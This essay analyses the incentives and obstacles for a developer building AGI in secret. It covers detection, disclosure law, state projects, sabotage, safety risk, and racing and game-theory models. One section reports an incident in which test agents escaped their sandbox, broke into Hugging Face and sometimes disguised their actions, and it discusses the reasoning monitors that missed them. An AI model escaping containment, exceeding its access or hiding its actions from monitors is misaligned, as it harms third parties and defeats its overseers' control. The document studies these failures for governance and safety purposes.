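Large clusters also use a great deal of electricity. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, so a million would draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on this study alone, and they can't rule out that a determined group could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may do much better than the program.

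But 100,000 chips would be very few for an AGI project. Davidson and colleagues assumed that by 2030 the largest AI company would have a thousand times as much computing power. A group small enough to escape notice would probably need a breakthrough that let it build AGI with far less hardware than its rivals.

Satellites are less of a threat to a well-known company's secret project because the locations of many of its data centres are already public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, but the images can't show what the chips are computing. It may also be unclear who is using the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle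 and Amazon, sometimes under secret arrangements. An outsider could watch a data centre for months without learning whether it was training a commercial product or an AGI that the company meant to keep for itself.

A secret project's researchers can reveal more about it than its buildings do. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The International Atomic Energy Agency now collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its inspections, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes doing the same for AI. AI companies already publish little about their best methods, so their silence would be weaker evidence of a secret project than the physicists' was. But colleagues would still wonder why several well-known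 researchers had suddenly stopped their usual work.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests interviewing researchers and the people close to them, and searching financial records for signs of hiring or rented chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that investigators could have such human sources in place within a year. Officials could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects these stings to work against private groups but probably not against states. If stings became common, a real secret project would have trouble recruiting because sensible candidates would suspect a trap.

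These proposals are meant to enforce international agreements that don't yet exist. For now, a government would mostly have to rely on its ordinary intelligence services, tax and financial records, and people who come forward.

### How likely detection is, and how soon

The most detailed estimates come from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. In one estimate, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and ends up with 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence interval) before the United States has unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write the scenario,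 reports that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

Neither figure estimates the chance of catching a private company. A company has far fewer resources than China for hiding a project, and its own government can search its offices. But nobody now inspects data centres in the way the plan requires, and a leading company openly owns or rents far more than 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. AI Futures Project also stresses that its members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

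Past nuclear projects give some idea of how long it takes to detect a secret one. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said they had been watching the site for years, and the plant had not yet enriched any uranium. Fordow is a favourable example, though, because detection succeeded there and nobody can list the sites that intelligence agencies missed.

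A new data centre also takes long enough to build that officials would have time to find it. They would have much less time if a company switched an existing data centre to secret work. If the company's lead were only four months, a rival could catch up before an investigation had got far.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that powerful models may have to learn from customers, which would make the project harder to hide because the company would have to show many people an up-to-date version. AI Futures Project expects secrecy to be feasible if AGI arrives in the next few years, except in this case. Both consider foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, likely to find out anyway.

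### What developers have to disclose

As of December 2026, the main American rule on models used only inside a company is California's SB 53, which took effect in January. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using a model internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months.

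California exempts these summaries from its public records law. A company could therefore obey the law and still keep its AGI secret from the public, though at least one state office would have some warning. If summaries are due quarterly, a four-month lead might be nearly over before one arrived. The law also requires a summary of risks, not a statement of what the model can do. A new team without revenue falls below the $500 million threshold and doesn't have to send one.

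New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, SB 315. Each state that requires reports makes it harder for a company to lie consistently, because officials in different states can compare what it has told them.

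The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training. But most duties begin when a company places a model on the European market. Under the Act's explanatory notes, some purely internal uses are exempt, although models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A legal dispute over whether the Act covers a secret model could outlast the developer's lead, and a company that sold nothing in Europe would have a strong case that the Act didn't apply.

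| Rule | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **European Union, AI Act (general-purpose models)** | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny compared with a $22 billion prize. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the European fine could reach about $2 billion, which a developer expecting that prize might still pay. A false report to a government endangers the people involved more than the company's finances, because it can make concealing a commercial project a crime and give prosecutors a document to start from.

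### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to public safety or a breach of the law. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing safety incidents, so an engineer or accountant who discovered the project might not qualify. An employee who objected only to the company keeping AGI for itself would need some other legal basis for protection. In Europe, the general protections for whistleblowers have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

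American securities law offers insiders money as well as protection. Someone whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the authorities collect. If a listed company misled its investors by hiding AGI, and the authorities collected $1 billion, the first insider to report it could earn $100 million to $300 million. That is more than most employees' shares are worth, and it gives each insider a reason to report before a colleague does.

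### Evaluators and auditors inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

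An evaluator who works in the building every day could notice what a quarterly report leaves out, such as a large block of computing power with no stated purpose. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company decides which models its evaluators see, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might know about an AGI but not be free to tell anyone. A new company that hasn't signed the accord doesn't have to let evaluators in.

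To develop AGI in secret, a company that has made these promises would have to deceive the evaluators, bring them into the secret or send them away. Sending them away would alert the government. The promises therefore make secrecy more awkward for today's leading companies, but are too weak to prevent it.

### Bringing in the White House

A secret project might choose to tell part of the government. In AI Futures Project's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that even completely selfish leaders would want to tell the White House. If they hid the project from the president and an employee exposed it, the president might be alarmed and shut it down. If they had already explained that the technology was dangerous and asked for help keeping it from China, the president would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

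The White House could then improve the project's security, discourage leaks and discredit anyone who talked. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could close the project without the president's approval. He also expects the president to lack the technical knowledge to judge whether the system is safe, and to avoid consulting many outside experts because each could leak the secret. The president would protect the project's leaders while depending on them for information.

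Leaders who cared only about money would lose little by sharing the gains. With logarithmic utility, a developer who would otherwise win $1 trillion needs a 50 percent chance of success for the project to be worthwhile. Giving away half the gains raises the required chance to 53 percent. Giving that half to the president would therefore make sense if presidential protection raised the chance of success by more than three percentage points.

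But the president doesn't have to settle for half. The developers would no longer have exclusive control, because the president, who commands the armed forces and can close their data centres, would have a say in how they used the system. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a member with more than half of the total power takes everything. The developers' technical knowledge protects them at first, but less so as the AGI becomes able to explain itself and do their jobs. A project leader who chose secrecy to gain political power would be giving the best tool for gaining it to the president, who is most able to use it.

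A president's support can also disappear, because presidents leave office and a successor might treat the arrangement as a scandal. State officials in California would still expect the developers' reports, unless federal law overrode state law. Congress and the courts would have less immediate power than the White House, but they could investigate for years after the project lost the president's support.

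### A project run by the state

The government might also run the project itself. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that one of the commission's members, Mike Kuiken, thought the programme would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years.

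Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, explain why governments might suddenly switch to such a programme. While basic scientific questions remain open, extra funding produces little progress. Once researchers know which engineering problems remain, a government can put thousands of people to work on them in parallel. Each state would then have a strong reason to do so before its rivals. Levin and Maas add that a government could secretly support private companies and spread the work over many sites, so a state project need not be a single government laboratory like Los Alamos.

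But a national project isn't inevitable. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated who would first build an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. After looking at who had led comparable inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, they gave a median estimate of 34 percent that a project led by the US government would be first. Eleven people's estimates are weak evidence, but they suggest that informed people think private companies will probably get there first.

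The need for public money is now a weaker argument for a state project than it was in 2020. Levin and Maas calculated that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year when they wrote. They thought private funders effectively could not support an effort on that scale. Anthropic alone now owes $69.8 billion for computing and other commitments over the next 12 months. A government could still combine several companies' chips, remove obstacles to building power plants and provide better security, but it no longer has to pay for the whole effort. AGI might also come from one unexpected discovery, leaving no long engineering phase for a government to take over.

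Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the effects of merging Western AI development into a single project. Companies would no longer race one another, and pooling their computing power might put the United States further ahead of China. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a larger bureaucracy could slow the American project. Government security would make the model weights harder to steal, but such a valuable target would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before the defences were ready.

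Merging the projects would most clearly affect power. Competing companies have reasons to sell good systems widely and the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and a single project would lack both checks. Forethought considers rules that would let many firms sell access to the system or would limit the project's right to lobby, but notes that the government could later abandon them, whereas companies that stopped competing wouldn't survive. It concludes, with low confidence, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

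The same features would make exclusive control more valuable to whoever ran the project. The project would have no Western rival a few months behind, and it could use state power to guard its lead. The original developers would get little of this added value. They might become well-paid contractors or officials, but the government would decide who could use the system. A scientist who mainly wants to take part in the work, or someone who expects high office, might be content with that. A founder with billions in shares would be closer to an owner forced to sell.

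Foreign governments would also know what to look for, and a state project would find it much harder to hide from the countries that supply its equipment than from the public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI, warns that a national project using existing supply chains could install components that China had already compromised. Making those parts in the United States would take years.

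### Sabotage by rival states

The strongest warning of foreign attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance because they could not accept being at its mercy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, and to attack power supplies or data centres if those failed. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying for dominance.

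Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would act so readily. Leaders have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a programme, while bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. On this last point they cite sceptics including Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in a RAND working paper, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

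Still, Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so two states could go to war with each believing it had a good chance of winning. But a rival that can steal the weights may prefer to have the system rather than destroy it.

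Sabotage that only delays a project matters much more when the developer has a short lead. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, broke roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009. Iran replaced them within months, so the attack did little to end its nuclear programme. But a delay of a few months would erase a company's four-month lead. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attempted attack on one component of an American AI data centre that would have shut the site down for months had it succeeded.

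An openly commercial company is a target too, so only part of this risk counts against secrecy. A secret project can avoid attack until foreign intelligence services find it, but after that its secrecy makes its position worse. Rivals will assume that people who hid an AGI had aggressive aims, and the project can't reassure them by showing them its plans. If it has also hidden from its own government, it has no state to defend it or threaten retaliation. Sabotaging a private company that officially has no such system is much less likely to start a war than bombing a national laboratory.

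### Prohibition, seizure and attack

How much a prohibition hurts the developers depends on whether they can return to commercial development. If officials find the project early and the company has broken no law, it may lose only some months of work and still have an extremely valuable product to sell. If it has lied to regulators or investors, the developers may also lose their shares and face prison. The company will probably have to tell more such lies the longer it keeps the project secret.

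Seizure lets the work continue under new owners, but American law limits it. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. The developers of a secret project would have trouble using either protection, because they would have to reveal the project to go to court, and their system would have no market price on which to base compensation.

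Even publicly known inventors have received little. After the Second World War, Congress gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that made them. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented a way of slowing neutrons that was essential to reactors. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for its use of the patent, according to Simone Turchetti's *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (2006).

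The amount of compensation can decide whether the project is worth attempting. The earlier developer with logarithmic utility and a $22 billion prize, who would have $1 million after failure, needs a 69 percent chance of success. If the project has an 80 percent chance when left alone, it looks worthwhile. A one in four chance that the government stops it first lowers the chance of success to 60 percent, and the developer should stay commercial. But if the government paid $100 million whenever it took the project over, attempting it would again be slightly better than the commercial path.

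A foreign attack brings the developer no compensation, and it can ruin the project even if no one at home decides to stop it. If foreign sabotage erased the project's lead in one of every ten remaining cases, the chance of success in this example would fall from 60 to 54 percent. The developer would then do better on the commercial path, even with a promise of $100 million for a seizure.

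## How safety risk and rival developers change the payoffs

Developers who build AGI in secret and keep it to themselves gain from it only if they can control it. So far, that control has been assumed. If the system pursues goals other than theirs, they may lose their money, their power or their lives.

### The risk of losing control

Misalignment threatens developers on the commercial path too, so only the additional risk from a secret project counts against secrecy. The developer in the earlier example assigns a utility of 0 to death, 1 to life on the commercial path and 1.25 to a successful secret project. If the commercial path has a 10 percent chance of ending in a fatal disaster, its average utility is 0.9, and the secret project needs a 72 percent chance of success to break even, down from 80 percent. But even if the secret project were otherwise certain to succeed, it would not be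 worthwhile if its own risk of a fatal disaster exceeded 28 percent.

The risk of losing control could also make the commercial path better even if a loss of control cost the developers only money. The developer with logarithmic utility and a $22 billion prize needs a 69 percent chance of success to prefer the secret project. If the project has an 80 percent chance of overcoming every other obstacle, a 14 percent risk of losing control is enough to bring its overall chance below that threshold.

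In AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy increases safety risk because it leaves only a few dozen people to judge whether the system is safe. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. That group might have to decide whether a system that behaves well is only pretending, or whether to retrain it so that staff can follow its reasoning, which would take time and money and make it somewhat less capable.

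Kokotajlo compares safety debates inside an AGI project to one in the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists did calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. He expects the AGI debates to have equally high stakes but more speculation and fewer calculations, because no known laws predict what goals a system will acquire in training. Rocket engineers can rely on known physical laws, and their rockets still sometimes explode. They can then fix the fault and try again, but some kinds of misalignment would lead an AGI to hide the fault from its makers. A single failure of that kind could be catastrophic if the system were more capable than the people overseeing it.

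He thinks the most likely result of such a project is a misaligned AGI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If he is right, the chance of success is below one half, which is too low to justify the project for a developer with logarithmic utility, even if the prize is $1 trillion. This is one person's judgement. The essay's more detailed percentages don't help much, because they add up to 95% and don't match its list of outcomes. The argument about the number of reviewers is easier to assess.

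Suppose a system has one fatal flaw and a group of 30 reviewers has an even chance of finding it. Ten such groups working independently would all miss it only about one time in 1,000. Real reviewers use similar methods and overlook similar things, so the improvement would be smaller. But outsiders may be less inclined to believe what the project's leaders want to hear. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), suggests that developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about abilities.

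### Letting outsiders check

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise not to develop AGI in secret, and wants company commitments and government rules to make the promise hard to break. Once a company's systems reached a set score on certain tests, it would have to publish its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish its argument that the models are safe, keep it up to date and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems.

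He once held nearly the opposite view. He thought openness would intensify the race and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He no longer expects announcements to make rivals race harder, and he now thinks he paid too little attention to the danger of a few people gaining too much power. He still opposes publishing model weights because terrorists could use them.

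As he worried earlier, test results and model access could still help rivals catch up. Whether this makes AGI more dangerous depends partly on what the leading developer would do with a longer lead. Disclosure could do harm by shortening the lead if the developer would use the extra months for safety work. But if it would use them to make the system more capable, the public would lose little from a closer race and gain many more reviewers.

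These proposals would stop a selfish developer from keeping the system's capabilities secret, but not from keeping exclusive control of it. A company could let 10,000 researchers look for faults while keeping the weights and reserving every profitable use for itself. It would get most of the safety benefit of outside scrutiny, but it would have to deal with the government, rivals and the public knowing what it had.

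### What the Hugging Face incident showed about detection

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never meant to release, so it is useful evidence about systems that a developer uses only internally.

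OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and unauthorised communication between agents. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after another internal alert.

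The victim therefore told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Even then, OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it replayed the recorded activity through a further expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions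 during training*). Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. The replay was also an easy test, since the company had spent months studying the behaviour it was looking for.

An incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This shows that the monitors can catch some escapes quickly, but not how many they miss.

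OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A company that sells access has to develop such safeguards for its customers, but a secret project would have to develop them for its own use while every month of its lead was valuable.

OpenAI gave three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated showed agents disguising some of their own actions, though only on a small scale.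 A few dozen people overseeing an AGI would have to rely on AI reviewers even more heavily, and those reviewers might share the AGI's faults.

The incident doesn't prove that secrecy causes such failures, since OpenAI is a well-known company with many staff and still missed the signs. A secret project could run the same monitors, and strict isolation from the internet might make an escape harder. However, OpenAI has since concluded that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)). Someone also has to stop work when an alert comes. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and safety, which it says came at significant cost and delayed its research. A secret project with a four-month lead would have a strong reason to decide that work could continue after an alert, as OpenAI's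 on-call staff did in June.

### How a race reduces safety

Competition can make any developer take such risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

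A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It measures how much more the team values its own success than a rival's, so it can be high without any hatred. A selfish developer who would get nothing from a rival's success has an e of 1, and one who would benefit half as much as from its own success has an e of 0.5.

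With two teams and µ = 1, if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same level of safety and have an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by one point. Winning instead of the rival is worth s × e, because either AI would succeed with probability s. The cut also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s × e = ½, so the team then has no reason to change its level of safety.

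When e is 1, this gives a safety level of one half and a 50 percent chance of disaster. When e is 0.5, the two effects balance at full safety, so there is no disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability x, more capable teams can choose more safety. Suppose the rival's safety is k times its capability, so its score is (1 − k) times its capability. If the first team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it can beat rivals that are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than those it could beat before. The team gains that extra chance of winning multiplied by s × e. It loses ε multiplied by x, the chance that it would have won anyway. If both teams follow the same rule, the gain equals the loss when k = 1/(1 + e). The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its average safety is 33 percent when e is 1 and 44 percent when e is 0.5.

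When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team must choose a level below s − Δ to overtake it. The second team would rather let the leader win if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. A leader ahead by 0.2 can choose at most 20 percent safety if e is 1, but 40 percent if e is 0.5.

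The table shows the chance of disaster with µ = 1, including the results of the same model for five teams.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is bad even for teams that care only about themselves. If two teams with an e of 1 both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning safely, for an average utility of one half. Racing with private or public information cuts that average to one sixth. The danger is smaller when skill matters more than recklessness. If µ is 2 and e is 1, the chance of disaster for two teams is zero with no information, 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information.

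Reducing e helps more in some cases than in others. With private information and µ = 1, the formula still gives a risk of about 33 percent when e is close to zero. A team with average capability can't safely slow down, even if it hardly cares who wins, because a less capable and more reckless team might then overtake it.

### Whether secrecy makes the race safer

Risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. A team that has nearly finished an AGI knows much more, so the low risk in that case is not a reason for it to keep its progress secret. Hiding its progress could instead move the race from public to private information. With two teams and µ = 1, that change makes no difference to the risk when e = 1 and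 raises it from 42 to 56 percent when e = 0.5.

A later analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, further weakens the case for secrecy. In the 2013 model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, whereas in the GovAI analysis a small advantage can improve a team's odds by a small or large amount. Teams that learn they are close may neglect safety to get ahead, while teams that learn they are far apart may compete less. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise the reduction in competition outweighs the neglect of safety, and it is better for teams to know how close they are.

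Real AI development probably involves enough luck for this to matter, since a team can be ahead on most measures and still miss the idea that makes AGI work. The GovAI analysis also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each team is then less responsible for the result.

Neither model quite fits a race between one secret project and one open company, because the secret team can follow its rival's products and announcements while the rival knows nothing about the secret team. An open company that believes it is well ahead might take more care than it would if it knew about the secret project. That would help protect everyone from its mistakes, but it would also make it easier for the secret team to win with few precautions.

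### A game between two developers

The racing model assumes that both teams compete and predicts how careful they will be. A simpler game can show when each would choose secrecy. Suppose two developers each choose between a secret project and openness, which here means the commercial path. If both are open, each gets 0.5. If only one is secret, its project succeeds with probability p. Success gives the secret developer 1 and the open developer l, while failure gives the secret developer 0 and the open developer 0.5. If both are secret, one of them wins with probability p, and each is equally likely to be the winner. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets l. If neither wins, both get 0.

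These payoffs fit the earlier developer with logarithmic utility, for whom failure means $1 million, the commercial path $1 billion and success $1 trillion. On that scale, an l of 0.2 corresponds to being left with about $16 million, and an l of −0.5 to about $1,000. A negative l could also represent living at the mercy of a hostile winner.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Average payoff | p = 0.3, l = 0.2 | p = 0.6, l = 0.2 | p = 0.45, l = −0.5 |
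|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, rival open | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Secret, rival open | p | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Open, rival secret | pl + 0.5(1 − p) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Secret, rival secret | p(1 + l)/2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

With a 30 percent chance of success, a developer does better by being open whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 0.50 instead of 0.30 against an open rival, and 0.41 instead of 0.18 against a secret one. Each developer therefore has reason to choose openness even without a promise from the other.

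At 60 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by choosing secrecy whatever its rival does, getting 0.60 instead of 0.50 if the rival is open and 0.36 instead of 0.32 if the rival is secret. Both therefore choose secrecy and get 0.36, although both would get 0.50 if they stayed open. Promising each other to stay open doesn't solve the problem, because each would want to break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs. Companies that deal with each other for years can often punish a broken promise later, but the winner of a race to AGI may be too strong to punish.

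The third column is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or abandon the hunt to catch a hare alone. Each developer prefers openness if the other is open and secrecy if the other is secret, so mutual openness and mutual secrecy are both stable. Mutual openness has a payoff more than four times as high, but developers may avoid it for fear of being the only open one, which has a payoff of just 0.05. Each should choose openness only if it thinks the other is at least 56 percent likely to do the same.

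Reassurance is much more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a developer that lets inspectors see how it uses its chips gives its rival a reason to stay open, and if the rival does, the developer has no reason to cheat. But suspicion can be just as powerful, and a false rumour that one developer has a secret project could lead both to start one.

Fairly small differences in the numbers can change the kind of game the developers are playing. With an l of 0.2 and p between 50 and 56 percent, each developer would like to be the only secret one, but prefers openness if the other is secret. When p is above 83 percent, both are better off with mutual secrecy than with mutual openness, because someone is very likely to win and each has an even chance of being the winner. Given the obstacles a secret project faces, its chances are probably lower than that.

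### When one developer's failure hurts both

The game assumes that a failed secret project hurts only its own developer, which makes sense for a leak or a police raid. But a misaligned AGI could ruin the open developer too. If every failure of a secret project left both developers with 0, an open developer facing a secret rival would get 0.06 instead of the 0.41 in the first column of the table, while one that joined the secret race would still get 0.18. Openness would then be the better choice only against an open rival, making the game a stag hunt. This happens once about two thirds of failures ruin both developers.

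If a rival is already running a secret project, an open developer may as well start its own and try to win, because staying out of the race wouldn't protect it from a disaster the rival caused. But this assumes that a second secret project wouldn't make a disaster more likely, and the racing model suggests that it would. If the race cut the chance of anyone winning from 30 percent to below 10 percent, the developer would do better to stay open.

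In the prisoner's dilemma, a smaller effect of the same kind is enough to change a developer's best response to a secret rival. Suppose failures are private again, but two competing projects are more careless than one. If their combined chance of success falls from 60 percent to below 53 percent, a developer that knows its rival is secret does better by staying open. It would still prefer secrecy if its rival were open. A developer might therefore try to convince its rival that it had already started a secret project, though it could hardly do so without revealing the project.

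Two open companies can also race recklessly, which would lower the 0.5 that each expects from openness. If that value fell to 0.25, even a secret project with a 30 percent chance of success might look attractive. But a disaster caused by an open rival would also harm the secret project's members, which would worsen their prospects too.

### Which kinds of openness help

Publishing everything would shorten the leading developer's head start, leaving it less time for safety. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six months to make an otherwise finished AI safe. With a lead of four months, it would finish two months after a less careful rival. A short lead is also a problem if safety measures slow the AI down, because only a developer far ahead can accept running its AI at a hundredth of its possible speed for a while.

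Bostrom's analysis depends heavily on what a developer discloses.

| What the developer discloses | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| **Research and code** | More rivals come close to the leader, which makes it harder for the leader to pause |
| **Capabilities and forecasts** | Outsiders can prepare and supervise, but the race may intensify and a government can more easily take over the project |
| **Safety methods and known risks** | Every developer can use them, with little harm if they reveal nothing else |
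| **Goals and management** | Rivals have less to fear if they can see that they would benefit from the project's success |

A developer can therefore best encourage a rival to be open by being open about its own safety methods and goals. This can raise l by convincing the rival that losing would be tolerable, and it reveals little that would help the rival win. Openness about research improves the loser's technical position more, but it also lets more teams join the race.

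Bostrom also sees a difficulty with starting open and closing later. This would give a developer the early benefits of sharing without shortening its lead at the end. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals can't treat its openness as a promise to share the finished AGI, and would have to expect it to turn secret when sharing mattered most.

### How much a promise to share would have to change

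A developer can try to change the game by promising part of its gains to others. The next table shows how far each payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with p = 0.6 and l = 0.2 would have to move to change the game. The money figures are for the developer with logarithmic utility.

| Change | Payoff needed | Equivalent in money | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reward for mutual openness | Above 0.6 | More than $4 billion each, instead of $1 billion | Openness is always better |
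| Compensate the loser | l above 0.33 | More than $100 million, instead of $16 million | Openness is better only against a secret rival |
| Reduce the winner's gain | Below 0.83 | Less than $100 billion, instead of $1 trillion | Openness is always better |

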